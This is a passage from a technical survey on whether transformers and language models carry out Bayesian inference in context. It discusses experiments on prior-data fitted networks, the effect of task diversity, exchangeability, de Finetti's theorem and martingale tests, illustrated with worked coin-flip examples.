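where H is entropy, U and V are the two coordinates of the current token as read with the old encoding, and U′ and V′ are those of the next token. R is the information that two separate chains can't use. At depth four the predicted limit is 2.237 bits. After 1,024 tokens, the exact predictor's regret was 2.299 bits and the two-layer network's was 2.309. This is a heavy cost. The source has only about 3.1 bits of real uncertainty per token, but the limiting loss is 5.3 bits, not much better than the 6 bits of guessing uniformly among 64 tokens.

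The change test replaced one or both coordinate tables after 256 tokens, without any signal to the network. For the exact predictor, the regrets of the two coordinates add up, so regret should be exactly twice as large with two new tables as with one. The network's regret at the end of the sequence was 0.173 bits with one new table and 0.350 bits with two, close to the 0.345 bits given by doubling the one-table figure before rounding. Any predictor that treats the coordinates separately and alike would also show this doubling. A more direct comparison is with the exact predictor's regret for two new tables, which was 0.355 bits.

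When the current token has not appeared before, the sequence contains no examples of what follows it. With a shared base, the rest of the sequence still shows which tokens are common overall. At depth one, after 64 tokens, this information improved the exact predictor's forecast by 0.799 bits over a uniform guess and the network's by 0.793 bits. With a uniform base, the rest of the sequence contains no useful information, and the network trained on that family stayed within about 0.0005 bits of a uniform guess. A rule that always followed token frequencies would have done about 0.34 bits worse than a uniform guess there. Each network therefore used other contexts only when they were informative in its training family.

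The last test measured copying, which here means raising the probability of whatever followed the current token earlier in the sequence. Feder and Urbanke trained one network on ordinary shared-base sequences and another on shuffled ones, from which it could learn how often tokens occur but not which tokens follow which. At depth three, after 64 tokens, the ordinary network had an advantage of 0.263 bits, close to the exact predictor's 0.262-bit advantage over a Bayesian predictor restricted to frequencies. At depth zero, token order carries no information, so looking for patterns in it should slightly increase the loss. It did, but more for the networks (0.06 to 0.07 bits after 32 tokens) than for the exact predictor (0.03 bits).

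Together, these results are much stronger evidence than a low average loss. The relabeled sequences were so improbable under the training prior that matching the exact predictor on them would have had almost no direct effect on the expected log loss during training.

### Where the coin networks departed from Bayes

The coin networks matched the exact predictor less reliably outside their training conditions. Feder and Urbanke tested both networks on coins whose bias changed from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 flips. The network trained on the uniform prior stayed within 0.009 bits of the exact predictor's regret, both here and on coins with a constant bias of 0.4. The network trained on the two-point prior deviated by up to 0.174 bits. This largest deviation came after 228 flips, when the network's regret was lower than the exact predictor's. That is possible because exact Bayesian prediction is optimal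 only on average over its own prior.

The likely reason is that the two networks had trained on different counts of heads. About 106 of 228 such flips will be heads. Under a uniform prior, every number of heads from 0 to 228 is equally likely, so the uniform-prior network had often trained on similar counts. For a coin with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, 106 heads would be at least ten standard deviations from the mean, so the other network had almost certainly never trained on a similar sequence, and its training did not determine how it would respond to one.

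The relabeled product source may have caused less trouble because each coordinate on its own still produced ordinary-looking counts. If so, a written prior can predict the network's behavior on unfamiliar data as long as the summaries it computes from that data are familiar.

### A finite set of tasks

Feder and Urbanke drew new parameters for every sequence, and they expect the match with exact Bayes to break down when training data are not fresh draws from a stable family. Raventós, Paul and colleagues had earlier shown one way this can happen in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), where they trained transformers on a fixed, finite collection of tasks.

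Each task was a vector w of eight numbers. The network received up to 16 examples, each with a random input x and a target y = w·x plus noise, and had to predict the targets. Before training, the researchers drew M vectors from a normal distribution. Every training sequence used one of these M vectors with new inputs and new noise. The network minimized squared error instead of log loss, so the ideal output was the mean of the posterior predictive distribution.

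Two Bayesian estimators serve as yardsticks. The first has the actual training distribution as its prior, with equal weight on each of the M vectors. It estimates w as a weighted average of them, where a vector gets more weight the better it fits the examples:

ŵ = Σᵢ aᵢ wᵢ, with aᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. No predictor can have a lower expected training loss than this finite-set estimator. The other yardstick is ridge regression, which is exact Bayes under the normal distribution that the M vectors came from:

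ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The rows of X are the example inputs, y contains their targets and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression is optimal for new tasks from the same normal distribution.

A one-dimensional case shows how the finite-set and ridge estimates differ. Suppose training used only two slopes, −1 and 1, with a noise variance of 0.25, and a prompt contains two examples, both with x = 1 and y = 0.5. The odds are about 3,000 to 1 that the slope is 1, so the finite-set estimate is 0.999. The ridge estimate is 1/2.25, or 0.444. With more identical examples, the finite-set estimate approaches 1 and the ridge estimate approaches 0.5.

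With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks behaved like the finite-set estimator, doing very well on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew further, they moved toward ridge regression much faster than the finite-set estimator did.

Raventós and colleagues then trained on more sequences per task while keeping the number of tasks fixed. Below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), more training moved the networks closer to the finite-set estimator, which minimizes the training loss. Above the threshold, more training moved them closer to ridge regression, even though solutions with lower training loss existed. Doubling the number of training steps gave the same threshold as doubling the number of sequences per step.

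At the threshold, the finite-set estimator still did significantly worse than ridge regression on new tasks, so tens of thousands of tasks were not simply a good approximation to the normal distribution. The networks were also not just remembering the training tasks imprecisely, because they outperformed a blurred version of the finite-set estimator. The researchers made this version by replacing each task in the finite prior with a small cloud of similar tasks, choosing the cloud size that worked best on new tasks.

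In the paper's title, "non-Bayesian" means that, above the threshold, the networks depart from Bayesian inference under the distribution that generated their training data. Their predictions are close to Bayesian inference under a different prior, the normal distribution from which the finite set of training tasks was drawn. When Raventós and colleagues drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution instead, the predictions were close to Bayesian inference under that distribution, so the networks don't have a fixed preference for ridge regression.

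### How diversity and training time select a predictor

A later paper, *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), treats this as a competition between a memorizing and a generalizing predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers on regression, classification and an urn task, in which each sequence lists balls drawn with replacement from one of D urns. The memorizing predictor infers which of the D training urns is probably in use, while the generalizing predictor estimates the mixture of balls from the observed frequencies, as a predictor with a uniform prior does for coins.

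In all three settings, the networks moved from memorizing to generalizing as the number of tasks grew. With an intermediate number of tasks, the networks at first resembled the generalizing predictor, but as training continued they came to resemble the memorizing one, so they lost their ability to handle new tasks.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain both effects by a tradeoff between loss and complexity. Memorizing usually fits the training data better, but it requires storing every task. Early in training the simpler generalizing solution has the advantage, and with enough data the lower loss of memorization outweighs its complexity. Their model describes a network's forecast as a weighted average

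forecast = a · M + (1 − a) · G

where M and G are the forecasts of the memorizing and generalizing predictors, and the weight a depends on training time and task diversity. It has three free parameters per setting. After fitting them on some training conditions, the researchers could predict the networks' outputs closely, including under conditions they had not used for fitting. This passes the test that an effective prior should meet, although someone first had to identify the two candidate predictors, which was possible only because the generating process was known.

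The two groups' findings leave open whether the threshold depends on how long a network is trained. Raventós and colleagues regard it as a sharp change in what training produces. They trained smaller networks for up to two million steps, and above the threshold the distance to ridge regression kept falling throughout. Wurgaft and colleagues find that the time until memorization takes over grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. If that trend continues without limit, any fixed training budget will seem to have a threshold, but a much longer run could move it. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from finite training with a shrinking step size. The existing runs don't fully settle the question, but both views imply that the training distribution alone does not determine which predictor a network will resemble.

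Mathematical models from 2026 reproduce parts of the pattern. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the training loss falls steadily with either 10 or 100 tasks, but the test loss rises during training with 10 tasks and falls with 100. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) studies functions that depend on their input only through one direction. With 24 input dimensions, the predicted crossover between memorizing and generalizing is at about 40 tasks, and experiments found it between 24 and 48. These thresholds are far lower than 2¹⁴, so how many tasks count as diverse depends heavily on the problem and the learner.

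### More examples than in training

A PFN can also leave its training conditions when it receives a dataset larger than those it trained on. An early version of TabPFN, the network for tables, trained on datasets of up to about 1,000 examples, yet its predictions kept improving when users gave it more. Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, argues that there is no reason to expect the network to keep updating the same prior on larger datasets, because training constrains it only at the sizes it covers. Beyond those sizes, its predictions need not match the posterior predictive distribution of any prior.

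Nagler explains the improvement without Bayesian inference. He treats the trained network as a fixed rule for turning a dataset D into a forecast q, and divides the rule's error into two parts:

q(y | x, D) − p(y | x) = [q(y | x, D) − E q(y | x, D)] + [E q(y | x, D) − p(y | x)]

Here p is the true distribution and E averages over datasets of the same size. The first bracket is the error due to the particular sample drawn, and its average square is the variance. The second is the bias, the error that remains after averaging over samples.

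The variance falls because the architecture uses attention, which computes weighted averages, so each example has less influence as the dataset grows. Nagler proves for a one-layer transformer that the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples, whatever the trained parameter values.

For the bias to vanish over a wide range of problems, the forecast at x must eventually depend only on examples very close to x. Attention gives more weight to similar examples, but it never gives the others zero weight. Nagler therefore expected TabPFN's variance to keep falling as the dataset grew beyond the training sizes, but not its bias.

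Nagler tested this on 500 simulated datasets with five input variables. The variance fell at the predicted rate, but the bias leveled off after about 1,000 examples. When he gave TabPFN only the examples nearest to each test point, the bias continued to fall, though the variance was slightly higher. An unsuitable prior could also cause a lasting bias, but it would not explain why the improvement stopped near the largest dataset size used in training. The experiment does not rule out that some prior would fit the network's forecasts on large datasets, but it shows that we should not assume the prior it was trained on will do so.

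Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Universal priors*, studied how to estimate many unknown rates from one count each, such as many drivers' accident rates from the number of accidents each had in one year. The latent task is the distribution of rates across drivers. They trained transformers without positional encodings on synthetic sets of n counts and tested them on longer sets.

In their model of such a transformer, the output for one item depends on that item and on the proportions of the different values in the input, but not on how many items there are. (This is related to the trouble the original PFN had with counting.) If the network matches exact Bayes at length n, it will then use a tempered posterior at a longer length m:

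posterior weight of θ ∝ prior(θ) × [probability of the data under θ]^(n/m)

The exponent makes m observations count only as much as n. Suppose a network of this kind has learned to predict a coin's next flip from ten flips under a uniform prior, and then receives 40 flips with 28 heads. The exponent is 1/4, so the network treats the data like seven heads in ten flips and gives the next flip a 0.667 probability of heads. Exact Bayesian inference would use all 40 flips and give 29/42, or 0.690.

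No fixed prior over biases can produce these forecasts at every length, though a test at a single length would not show this. If 70% of the flips are heads, the tempered forecast stays at 0.667 however many flips there are. For an exact predictor to settle on 0.667, its prior must allow biases at or arbitrarily near that value. But then it would also settle on 0.667 if two thirds of the flips were heads, whereas the tempered forecast in that case is 0.639.

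To check the theory, Cannella and colleagues trained transformers on a prior with only two possible distributions of rates, which made the exact calculation easy. They compared the networks' outputs on inputs longer than those in training with tempered posteriors for a range of exponents. The exponent that matched best was close to n/m for each combination of training and test length. The theory also implies that errors stop shrinking when the input becomes much longer than in training, and the errors of networks trained on 512 counts showed signs of leveling off. These networks had no positional encoding, so the exponent may differ in a language model.

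### What determines the effective prior

Changing the network or its training can shift the effective prior even if the written prior stays the same. Raventós and colleagues found that stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, lowered the number of tasks needed for the switch to ridge regression. Adding layers or width to their smaller networks raised that number, presumably because a larger network can memorize more tasks. Widening the larger networks made no difference, so limited capacity to memorize tasks is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

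The threshold also rose with the difficulty of the task, from about 2¹⁴ tasks with eight input dimensions to 2¹⁵ with 16 and 2¹⁶ with 32. The space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the dimension, so a network that only interpolated between known tasks should have needed far more.

Chance can also affect the result. Feder and Urbanke's two four-layer networks for the hidden encoding had the same architecture, training prior and amount of training. One ended with a gap of 0.069 bits and the other with 0.019, so the second had learned to use the hidden structure much better.

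The effective prior therefore depends on the architecture and training as well as the data, so a description of the training data is not enough to establish it. It can be the written prior, as it very nearly was for most of Feder and Urbanke's networks. It can also be broader than the distribution the network trained on, or simpler, ignoring some of the structure. Outside the training conditions, there may be no single prior that fits. A prior inferred from a network's forecasts needs checking at other context lengths and on other kinds of data before anyone relies on it there.

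## Exchangeable data and ordered text

A network's forecasts have an effective prior only if they are consistent with each other in the way Bayes' rule requires. De Finetti's theorem gives an exact condition for this when the order of the data doesn't matter. PFN training data satisfy the condition by construction, but text doesn't, so some conclusions about PFNs need a different argument before they apply to language models.

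### De Finetti's theorem

A sequence is exchangeable if its probability stays the same when its items are reordered:

p(x₁, …, x_n) = p(x_σ(1), …, x_σ(n)) for every length n and every reordering σ

A coin from the mint that makes equal numbers of coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8 is flipped three times. The sequence heads-heads-tails has probability ½(0.8² × 0.2 + 0.2² × 0.8) = 0.08, as do heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads. The flips are independent only if the bias is known. Otherwise, a first head raises the probability of heads on the second flip from 0.5 to 0.68.

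De Finetti proved the converse. If an infinite sequence of flips is exchangeable, there is exactly one prior π over biases for which

p(x₁, …, x_n) = ∫ θ^h (1 − θ)^(n−h) dπ(θ)

where h is the number of heads. Anyone whose forecasts treat order as irrelevant therefore forecasts like a Bayesian with some prior over biases. For other kinds of data, a whole probability distribution over possible observations takes the place of θ. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, stress that exchangeability describes a forecaster's information and not a physical process. Nobody chose the contents of a given urn at random, but someone who doesn't know them can forecast the draws as if somebody had.

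The theorem needs a sequence that is infinite or could be extended indefinitely, according to *Separate Exchangeability as Modeling Principle in Bayesian Nonparametrics* (2021). The bad predictor described earlier gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first flip, 0.1 after a head and 0.9 after a tail. For two flips, it gives heads-tails and tails-heads the same probability, 0.45, so the pair is exchangeable. Yet no prior over biases matches it, because any prior that gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first flip gives two heads a probability of at least 0.25, and this predictor gives 0.05. With a third flip, the sequence is no longer exchangeable, because heads-heads-tails has probability 0.045 and heads-tails-heads has probability 0.405.

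Fortini and Petrone also state the condition in terms of forecasts alone. An infinite sequence is exchangeable if and only if, at every point in it:

- reordering the past observations leaves the next forecast unchanged, and
- swapping the next two observations leaves their joint probability unchanged.

After seven heads in ten flips, a forecaster with a uniform prior over the coin's chance of heads gives heads-then-tails a probability of (8/12)(4/13) and tails-then-heads a probability of (4/12)(8/13), both about 0.205. A network that ignores the order of its input automatically makes the same prediction however the past observations are ordered, but it has to learn to give future observations the same joint probability in any order.

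### Recovering the latent task from forecasts

A PFN's designer draws a latent task and then draws the data points independently, which makes each dataset exchangeable. The network outputs only forecasts and never a posterior over latent tasks, but de Finetti's theorem makes it possible to recover one. Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, describe the method for autoregressive models. For the coin, it works like this:

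1. Start with the observed data, such as seven heads in ten flips.
2. Sample the next flip from the network's forecast and add it to the data.
3. Continue for thousands of flips and record the share of heads.
4. Go back to the observed data and repeat the simulation many times.

The distribution of the recorded shares approximates the posterior over the coin's bias. With exact forecasts under a uniform prior, the shares have a mean of 0.667 and a standard deviation of 0.13. Under the mint's prior, about 256 in every 257 simulations end with a share near 0.8, and the rest end near 0.2. If the simulations start without any observed flips, the distribution approximates the prior instead.

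A single forecast doesn't contain this information, because a forecast of 0.798 could come from someone who knows about the mint or from someone who is certain that the bias is exactly 0.798. Their simulations would differ, because all the shares end up at 0.798 for the person who is certain. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use the same idea to separate uncertainty that more data would remove from randomness that would remain even if the latent task were known.

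Small errors in a trained network's forecasts can build up over a long simulation. Ye and Namkoong show that the log loss over whole sequences limits the error in the recovered posterior, and that building exchangeability into the network helps. They apply the method to units such as question-answer pairs or documents, and don't expect tokens to be exchangeable.

### The martingale property

Ten different examples have more than 3.6 million orderings, so nobody can check them all on a large model. A consequence of exchangeability is easier to test. The martingale property says that, given the same observed data, the forecast for the next item equals the forecast for any later item:

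p(x_{n+1} = z | x₁, …, x_n) = p(x_{n+k} = z | x₁, …, x_n) for every k ≥ 1

Exchangeable forecasts always have this property, since the eleventh and twelfth flips could trade places. After seven heads in ten flips, a forecaster with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the eleventh flip. The forecast for the twelfth will be 9/13 if the eleventh is heads and 8/13 if it is tails. The average of these two, weighted by their current probabilities, is

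(2/3)(9/13) + (1/3)(8/13) = 26/39 = 2/3

The forecaster knows that the forecast will change, but the expected change is zero. The bad predictor lacks this property, because after a head it gives heads a probability of 0.1 on the next flip and 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 on the one after that.

Falck and colleagues use a drug trial to show why this matters in practice. Halfway through a 100-patient trial, a company asks a language model to simulate the remaining 50 patients and uses the result to decide whether to stop early. The simulated patients provide no new evidence about the drug. If generating them shifts the model's forecasts on average, the model is treating its own output as evidence, which Falck and colleagues call "introspective hallucinations". They therefore based their tests of language models on the martingale property.

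### Three forecasters for whom order matters

**A forecaster that moves halfway.** Suppose a forecaster starts at 0.5 and moves halfway toward each new result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. From a forecast of p, the average next forecast is

p × (p + 1)/2 + (1 − p) × p/2 = p

so the martingale property holds. But the forecast is 0.375 after heads-tails and 0.625 after tails-heads. The martingale property is therefore necessary for exchangeability but not sufficient. *A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning* discusses a general version of this rule, known as exponential smoothing. What it lacks is stationarity, because its statistics change over time. A sequence is exchangeable exactly when it is stationary and has the martingale property. Here the first two flips are both heads with probability 0.375, while for the second and third flips the probability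 is 0.406. *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026) makes the same point in general: the property constrains forecasts for single future items, but not for pairs.

Still, *From Drift to Coherence* points out that the martingale property alone implies a latent variable. *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021) summarizes a result that the forecasts and the observed frequencies must converge to the same limit, which plays the role of the latent task. For the halfway forecaster, the only possible limits are 0 and 1, because any other forecast keeps moving. After heads-tails, its forecast of 0.375 is also the probability that its simulated flips will eventually be all heads. Neither a coin that always lands heads nor one that always lands tails could have produced the two flips already seen, so the latent variable need not explain the data.

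**A Bayesian with an unknown Markov chain.** This forecaster thinks that each flip may depend on the one before. The probabilities of heads after a head and of heads after a tail are both unknown, with separate uniform priors. Consider two sequences with five heads each:

| Observed flips | Forecast of heads on flip 11 | Forecast of heads on flip 12 |
|---|---|---|
| HTHTHTHTHT | 5/6 = 0.833 | 10/42 = 0.238 |
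| HHHHHTTTTT | 1/6 = 0.167 | 10/42 = 0.238 |

The forecast for flip 11 depends on order, and the forecast for flip 12 differs from it, so both exchangeability and the martingale property fail. Yet every forecast comes from Bayes' rule with a stated prior. Fortini and Petrone note that versions of de Finetti's theorem cover Markov chains. These versions require the probability to stay the same only under reorderings that keep the first item and the number of each kind of transition. Feder and Urbanke's Markov-chain networks, which came close to exact Bayesian prediction, are real examples.

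**A Bayesian who expects drift.** Suppose that coins from the mint don't change during the first ten flips, but before each later flip, a coin with a bias of 0.8 has a 10% chance of permanently wearing down to 0.2. After seven heads in ten flips, the exact forecast of heads is 0.738 for the eleventh flip and 0.684 for the twelfth. The forecast declines without any new data because the forecaster expects the probability of heads to fall. A test of the martingale property would reject this forecaster even though its forecasts are correct.

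Statisticians use many forecasting rules that violate the property. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) lists examples such as online logistic regression and kernel estimators, and argues that assuming the property can be too limiting. It proposes a weaker condition under which sequences still become exchangeable in the long run.

### Few-shot examples and the documents behind them

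The tokens of a document are not exchangeable, since "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" report different events. A few-shot prompt shows a model several solved examples of a task before a new one. If an experimenter draws these examples independently, their order carries no information. But the language model learned from documents in which lists often have an order, such as countries listed alphabetically, events by date and exercises by difficulty.

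*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) assumes that the examples within a task are exchangeable and treats any effect of their order as the model's deviation from the ideal predictor. This is right if the ideal predictor is defined for the experimenter's procedure. But language models are pretrained to predict documents, and the exact Bayesian predictor for documents should use order wherever it is informative.

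We can see the difference with a forecaster who thinks there is a 90% chance that a sequence comes from an ordinary coin with a uniform prior on its bias, and a 10% chance that it comes from the unknown Markov chain. All three sequences below have five heads and five tails:

| Observed flips | Probability of the Markov chain | Forecast of heads |
|---|---|---|
| HTHTHTHTHT | 0.84 | 0.779 |
| HHHHHTTTTT | 0.51 | 0.331 |
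| HTTHHTHTTH | 0.11 | 0.481 |

The forecaster started out fairly confident that order doesn't matter, but order still has a large effect when the flips form a pattern and little effect when they look shuffled. This gives a way to distinguish reasonable order effects from bias in a language model. If the effects come from sensible inferences about the kind of list, they should be small for lists that look random and larger for lists that look sorted. Such inferences would be a harder way to explain a model that gives extra weight to the last example whatever the list looks like.

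Order effects can also add little to a model's prediction loss. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) argues that a model whose predictions depend on the order of examples cannot exactly match a Bayesian predictor for exchangeable data, but that its total log loss can stay close to that predictor's. Suppose the Bayesian predictor gives a probability of 0.667, while a model gives 0.68 for one order of the examples and 0.65 for another. Each error adds less than a thousandth of a bit to the expected log loss. A test of exchangeability can therefore detect deviations so small that removing them would barely reduce the training loss.

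### Partial exchangeability and topic models

Exchangeability can be partial. De Finetti's example has two coins that look almost alike. The flips of each coin are exchangeable among themselves, but a flip of one can't be swapped with a flip of the other. Each coin has its own bias, and a joint prior over the two biases determines how much the flips of one coin reveal about the other.

Suppose the mint sells coins in pairs, and the two coins in a pair are of the same kind 90% of the time. After seven heads in ten flips of one coin, the forecast probability of heads is 0.798 for its next flip and 0.738 for the first flip of the other coin. Without those ten flips, the forecast for the other coin would have been 0.5.

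*Deep de Finetti* (Zhang, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) suggests that some parts of a text could also be exchangeable, such as the items in a list of fruits and perhaps sentences that contribute separately to a paragraph. It goes further for topics, because an article about hurricanes would still be recognizably about hurricanes if its words were reordered, even though its sentences would be destroyed.

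Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a standard topic model, treats the words in a document as exchangeable. Each topic is a probability distribution over words. The model draws a mixture of topics for each document, then produces each word by drawing a topic from the mixture and a word from that topic. The topic mixture is the latent task. If LDA describes one aspect of text well enough, a language model that predicts words well should have information about the topic mixture.

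### Finding topics inside language models

Zhang and colleagues tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input. They trained the probes to estimate a document's topic mixture and kept the language model's weights fixed.

The first experiment used text generated by LDA, so that de Finetti's theorem applied exactly. There were 10,000 documents of 100 words each, with five topics and a vocabulary of 1,000 words. When most documents had a dominant topic, a probe on a small autoregressive transformer identified the main topic 82.8% of the time, compared with 87% for LDA, which was the correct model of the data. When the topics were more evenly mixed, the probe reached 70.5% and LDA reached 79.6%.

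A simpler explanation for these results is that the probe might be inferring the topic itself from the words that the network passes on, since individual words reveal a lot about the topic. A basic word embedder trained together with the probe did better than the transformer, reaching 85.8% in the easier setting. To test this explanation, the researchers trained five transformers on data from five different sets of topics and probed each of them on all five datasets. The probes did well only on data from the topics their transformer had been trained on. The transformers had therefore learned something about their own topics beyond a separate code for each word.

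For natural text, Zhang and colleagues used posts from online newsgroups and Wikipedia articles. Since nobody knows the true topics of these texts, the probes had to match the mixtures that LDA inferred. With 20 topics, they agreed with LDA on the main topic at these rates:

| Network | Newsgroup posts | Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 61.4% | 86.7% |
| GPT-2 Large, 774 million | 62.4% | 88.5% |
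| Llama 2, 7 billion | 62.6% | 87.3% |
| BERT, 110 million | 56.3% | 84.9% |
| GPT-2 with random weights | 27.3% | 58.1% |

As a control, a probe on the untrained GPT-2 reached 58.1% on Wikipedia, compared with 5% for random guessing, because even random weights preserve some information about the words. Training adds about 30 percentage points. On the newsgroup posts, topics were easier to recover at positions where the language model predicted the text better, even after accounting for position in the document and how predictable the document was overall.

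So language models represent topics, and this representation is related to prediction, but the evidence that they infer topics by Bayes' rule is weaker. A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it in its forecasts or weights it correctly. BERT, which fills in masked words instead of predicting the next one, came close to the autoregressive models on Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that LDA's topics are unlikely to be the ones a language model uses. *Explicit Bayesian Inference to Uncover the Latent Themes of Large Language Models* (2025) infers topics from the language models themselves. Using these topics to choose prompt examples improved classification and summarization, which suggests that such topics matter for in-context learning.

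### What does not depend on exchangeability

The link between log loss and the posterior predictive distribution does not require exchangeable data, so it also holds for text. But text, unlike exchangeable data, is not guaranteed to have a latent task that makes the observations conditionally independent, with a unique prior over such tasks. For ordered data, researchers have to propose the latent tasks, as Xie and colleagues did with their hidden Markov models, or find a weaker symmetry that the data satisfy.

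Under such a proposal, researchers can still look for the posterior inside a network. In *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models with four hidden states. For these sequences, the posterior over the next hidden state contains everything in the past relevant to the next token. In 90.8% of cases, a linear probe identified the most probable state under this posterior. One token later, when prediction required a new posterior, the probe's accuracy for the old one fell to 66.6%. The network had mostly kept the information needed for its next prediction. With exchangeable data, by contrast, a fixed summary such as the number of heads and tails is enough.

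Simulating the future is less reliable for ordered text. A language model that continues a document may change the subject or end the text, so there may be no long-run frequency to record. The method remains useful for repeated units, such as survey answers, if the model treats them as exchangeable.

If a language model fails a test based on order or on the martingale property, this shows only that its forecasts are not those of a Bayesian who regards the examples as exchangeable. Such a failure matters in a drug trial, where the patients' order is known to be irrelevant. But the model could still be Bayesian under a prior in which lists have an order or quantities drift. To rule that out, a researcher has to specify such a prior and show that its forecasts don't match the model's either.

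## Networks that ignore the order of examples and networks that use it

The original PFN cannot respond to the order of the examples in its input, while a language model can. A network can ignore order without following Bayes' rule, so this property alone does not make a PFN Bayesian. A network that can use order can also learn to ignore it almost completely.

### How the original PFN ignores order

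A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), and attention updates each vector with a weighted average of information from other tokens. Attention alone contains no information about a token's position, so language models add positional encodings. Müller and colleagues left these encodings out of the PFN.

The PFN doesn't use token positions, so if inputs and outputs were separate tokens, nothing would link each output y to its input x. The PFN therefore converts x and y into vectors of the same length and adds them, making each example a single token. Every example attends to (draws information from) every other example. A query, a new input whose output the network has to predict, attends to the examples but not to other queries, so one pass can handle many queries without any of them affecting the others.

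In a language model, each example takes up several tokens. "Albert Einstein was German" takes at least four, and their order matters. The model also has a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. This allows training on every token of a document at once without showing the model the tokens it has to predict.

A language model without positional encodings would still be sensitive to the order of its examples, because the causal mask also depends on order. If example A comes before example B, then after one layer B's vector contains information about A, but A's vector contains nothing about B. Swapping the examples reverses this, so from the second layer on, a later token receives different information.

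### Whether invariance makes a PFN Bayesian

To test how much permutation invariance matters, Müller and colleagues also trained a network with the usual positional encodings on data from a Gaussian process. The effect of invariance "only slowly increases with sequence length", and it was much smaller than the effect of their bar-chart output. This fits the argument from log loss that training pushes any sufficiently flexible network toward ignoring order, because the exact predictor for exchangeable data ignores it. A network with the invariance built in does not have to learn it.

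A network can also ignore the order of its examples and learn nothing from them. Nagler's extreme example is a network that gives the same forecast whatever the data. A constant forecast of 0.5 for coin flips does at least match the prior of someone certain that the coin is fair.

An order-blind predictor can also match no prior at all, as Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, show with a small example. In terms of coins, their predictor gives heads a probability of 2/3 on each of the first two flips, whatever the first one shows. On the third flip, the probability of tails equals the share of heads so far. Swapping the first two flips never changes this forecast. But after one head, the probability of tails is 1/3 for the second flip and

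(2/3)(1) + (1/3)(1/2) = 5/6

for the third. The predictor violates the martingale property, so its forecasts cannot come from any prior over biases.

It is less clear whether trained PFNs have this fault. In *Position*, a 2025 paper by the inventors of PFNs, a network extended datasets with its own predictions. The standard deviation of its forecasts shrank slightly over the first few steps and then settled, which the paper considers a violation of the martingale property. But an exact Bayesian predictor's forecasts would also narrow on average. After seven heads in ten coin flips, a predictor with a uniform prior gives the next flip a variance of 0.2222. After one more simulated flip, the variance is 0.2130 or 0.2367, depending on the result, and the weighted average is 0.2209. The martingale property keeps the average forecast fixed, but not the average spread, so this experiment doesn't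 show that the network departed from Bayesian prediction.

### One head or a hundred

The PFN's design has a cost when examples are identical. Suppose a dataset consists of h heads and t tails. In the first layer, let a and b be the attention scores of the two kinds of token, and v_H and v_T the vectors they contribute. Attention then produces

(h·eᵃ·v_H + t·eᵇ·v_T) / (h·eᵃ + t·eᵇ)

If there are no tails, h cancels and the result is v_H, whether the dataset has one head or 100. Every later layer receives the same input in both cases, so the forecast must be the same. But under a uniform prior, the correct probability of another head is 2/3 after one head and 101/102, about 0.990, after 100.

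A network that always answers 2/3 has an expected loss 0.52 bits higher than the exact predictor's after 100 heads, and one that always answers 0.990 has an expected loss 1.32 bits higher after one head. A similar problem arises with datasets that contain both outcomes, because multiplying h and t by ten leaves the attention output unchanged. Only the shares of heads and tails reach the rest of the network, as in the model that Cannella and colleagues used for longer inputs.

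The *Position* paper confirms the failure with a trained network. Each training dataset came from a coin with a randomly drawn probability of heads. The trained PFN could not approximate the correct answers for datasets with varying numbers of heads and no tails. Examples with continuous inputs are almost never identical, which may be why the original Gaussian process tests didn't reveal the problem.

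The 2025 version of TabPFN works around the cancellation of the number of identical examples in attention by adding random noise features when it makes predictions, which makes those examples distinguishable. The inventors would prefer a more robust solution and suggest zero attention as a first step. Zero attention adds an extra token with a score of zero and a vector of zeros, which contributes e⁰ = 1 to the denominator and nothing to the numerator. The number of identical examples then no longer cancels.

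For coins, this can be enough for an exact answer. Let eᵃ and eᵇ both be ½, and let heads contribute +½ and tails −½. If a later layer adds ½ to the attention output, the result is

½ + (h − t) / (2(h + t + 2)) = (h + 1) / (h + t + 2)

This is the forecast under a uniform prior. The extra token has the same effect as two imaginary flips, one head and one tail. The calculation shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. The repaired network is still permutation-invariant, so the counting failure comes from averaging without a fixed reference point, not from invariance itself. Positional encodings are another way to fix the failure, because they make the hundredth head different from the first.

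### Three ways to encourage exchangeability

Ye and Namkoong compared three ways of making an autoregressive transformer treat its examples as exchangeable:

- **Data augmentation:** training on the same data in many different orders.
- **A penalty in the loss:** penalizing violations of the martingale property between the next item and the one after it.
- **A changed architecture:** removing the positional encodings, putting each input and output into one token, and changing the attention mask. They call the result the Exchangeable Transformer.

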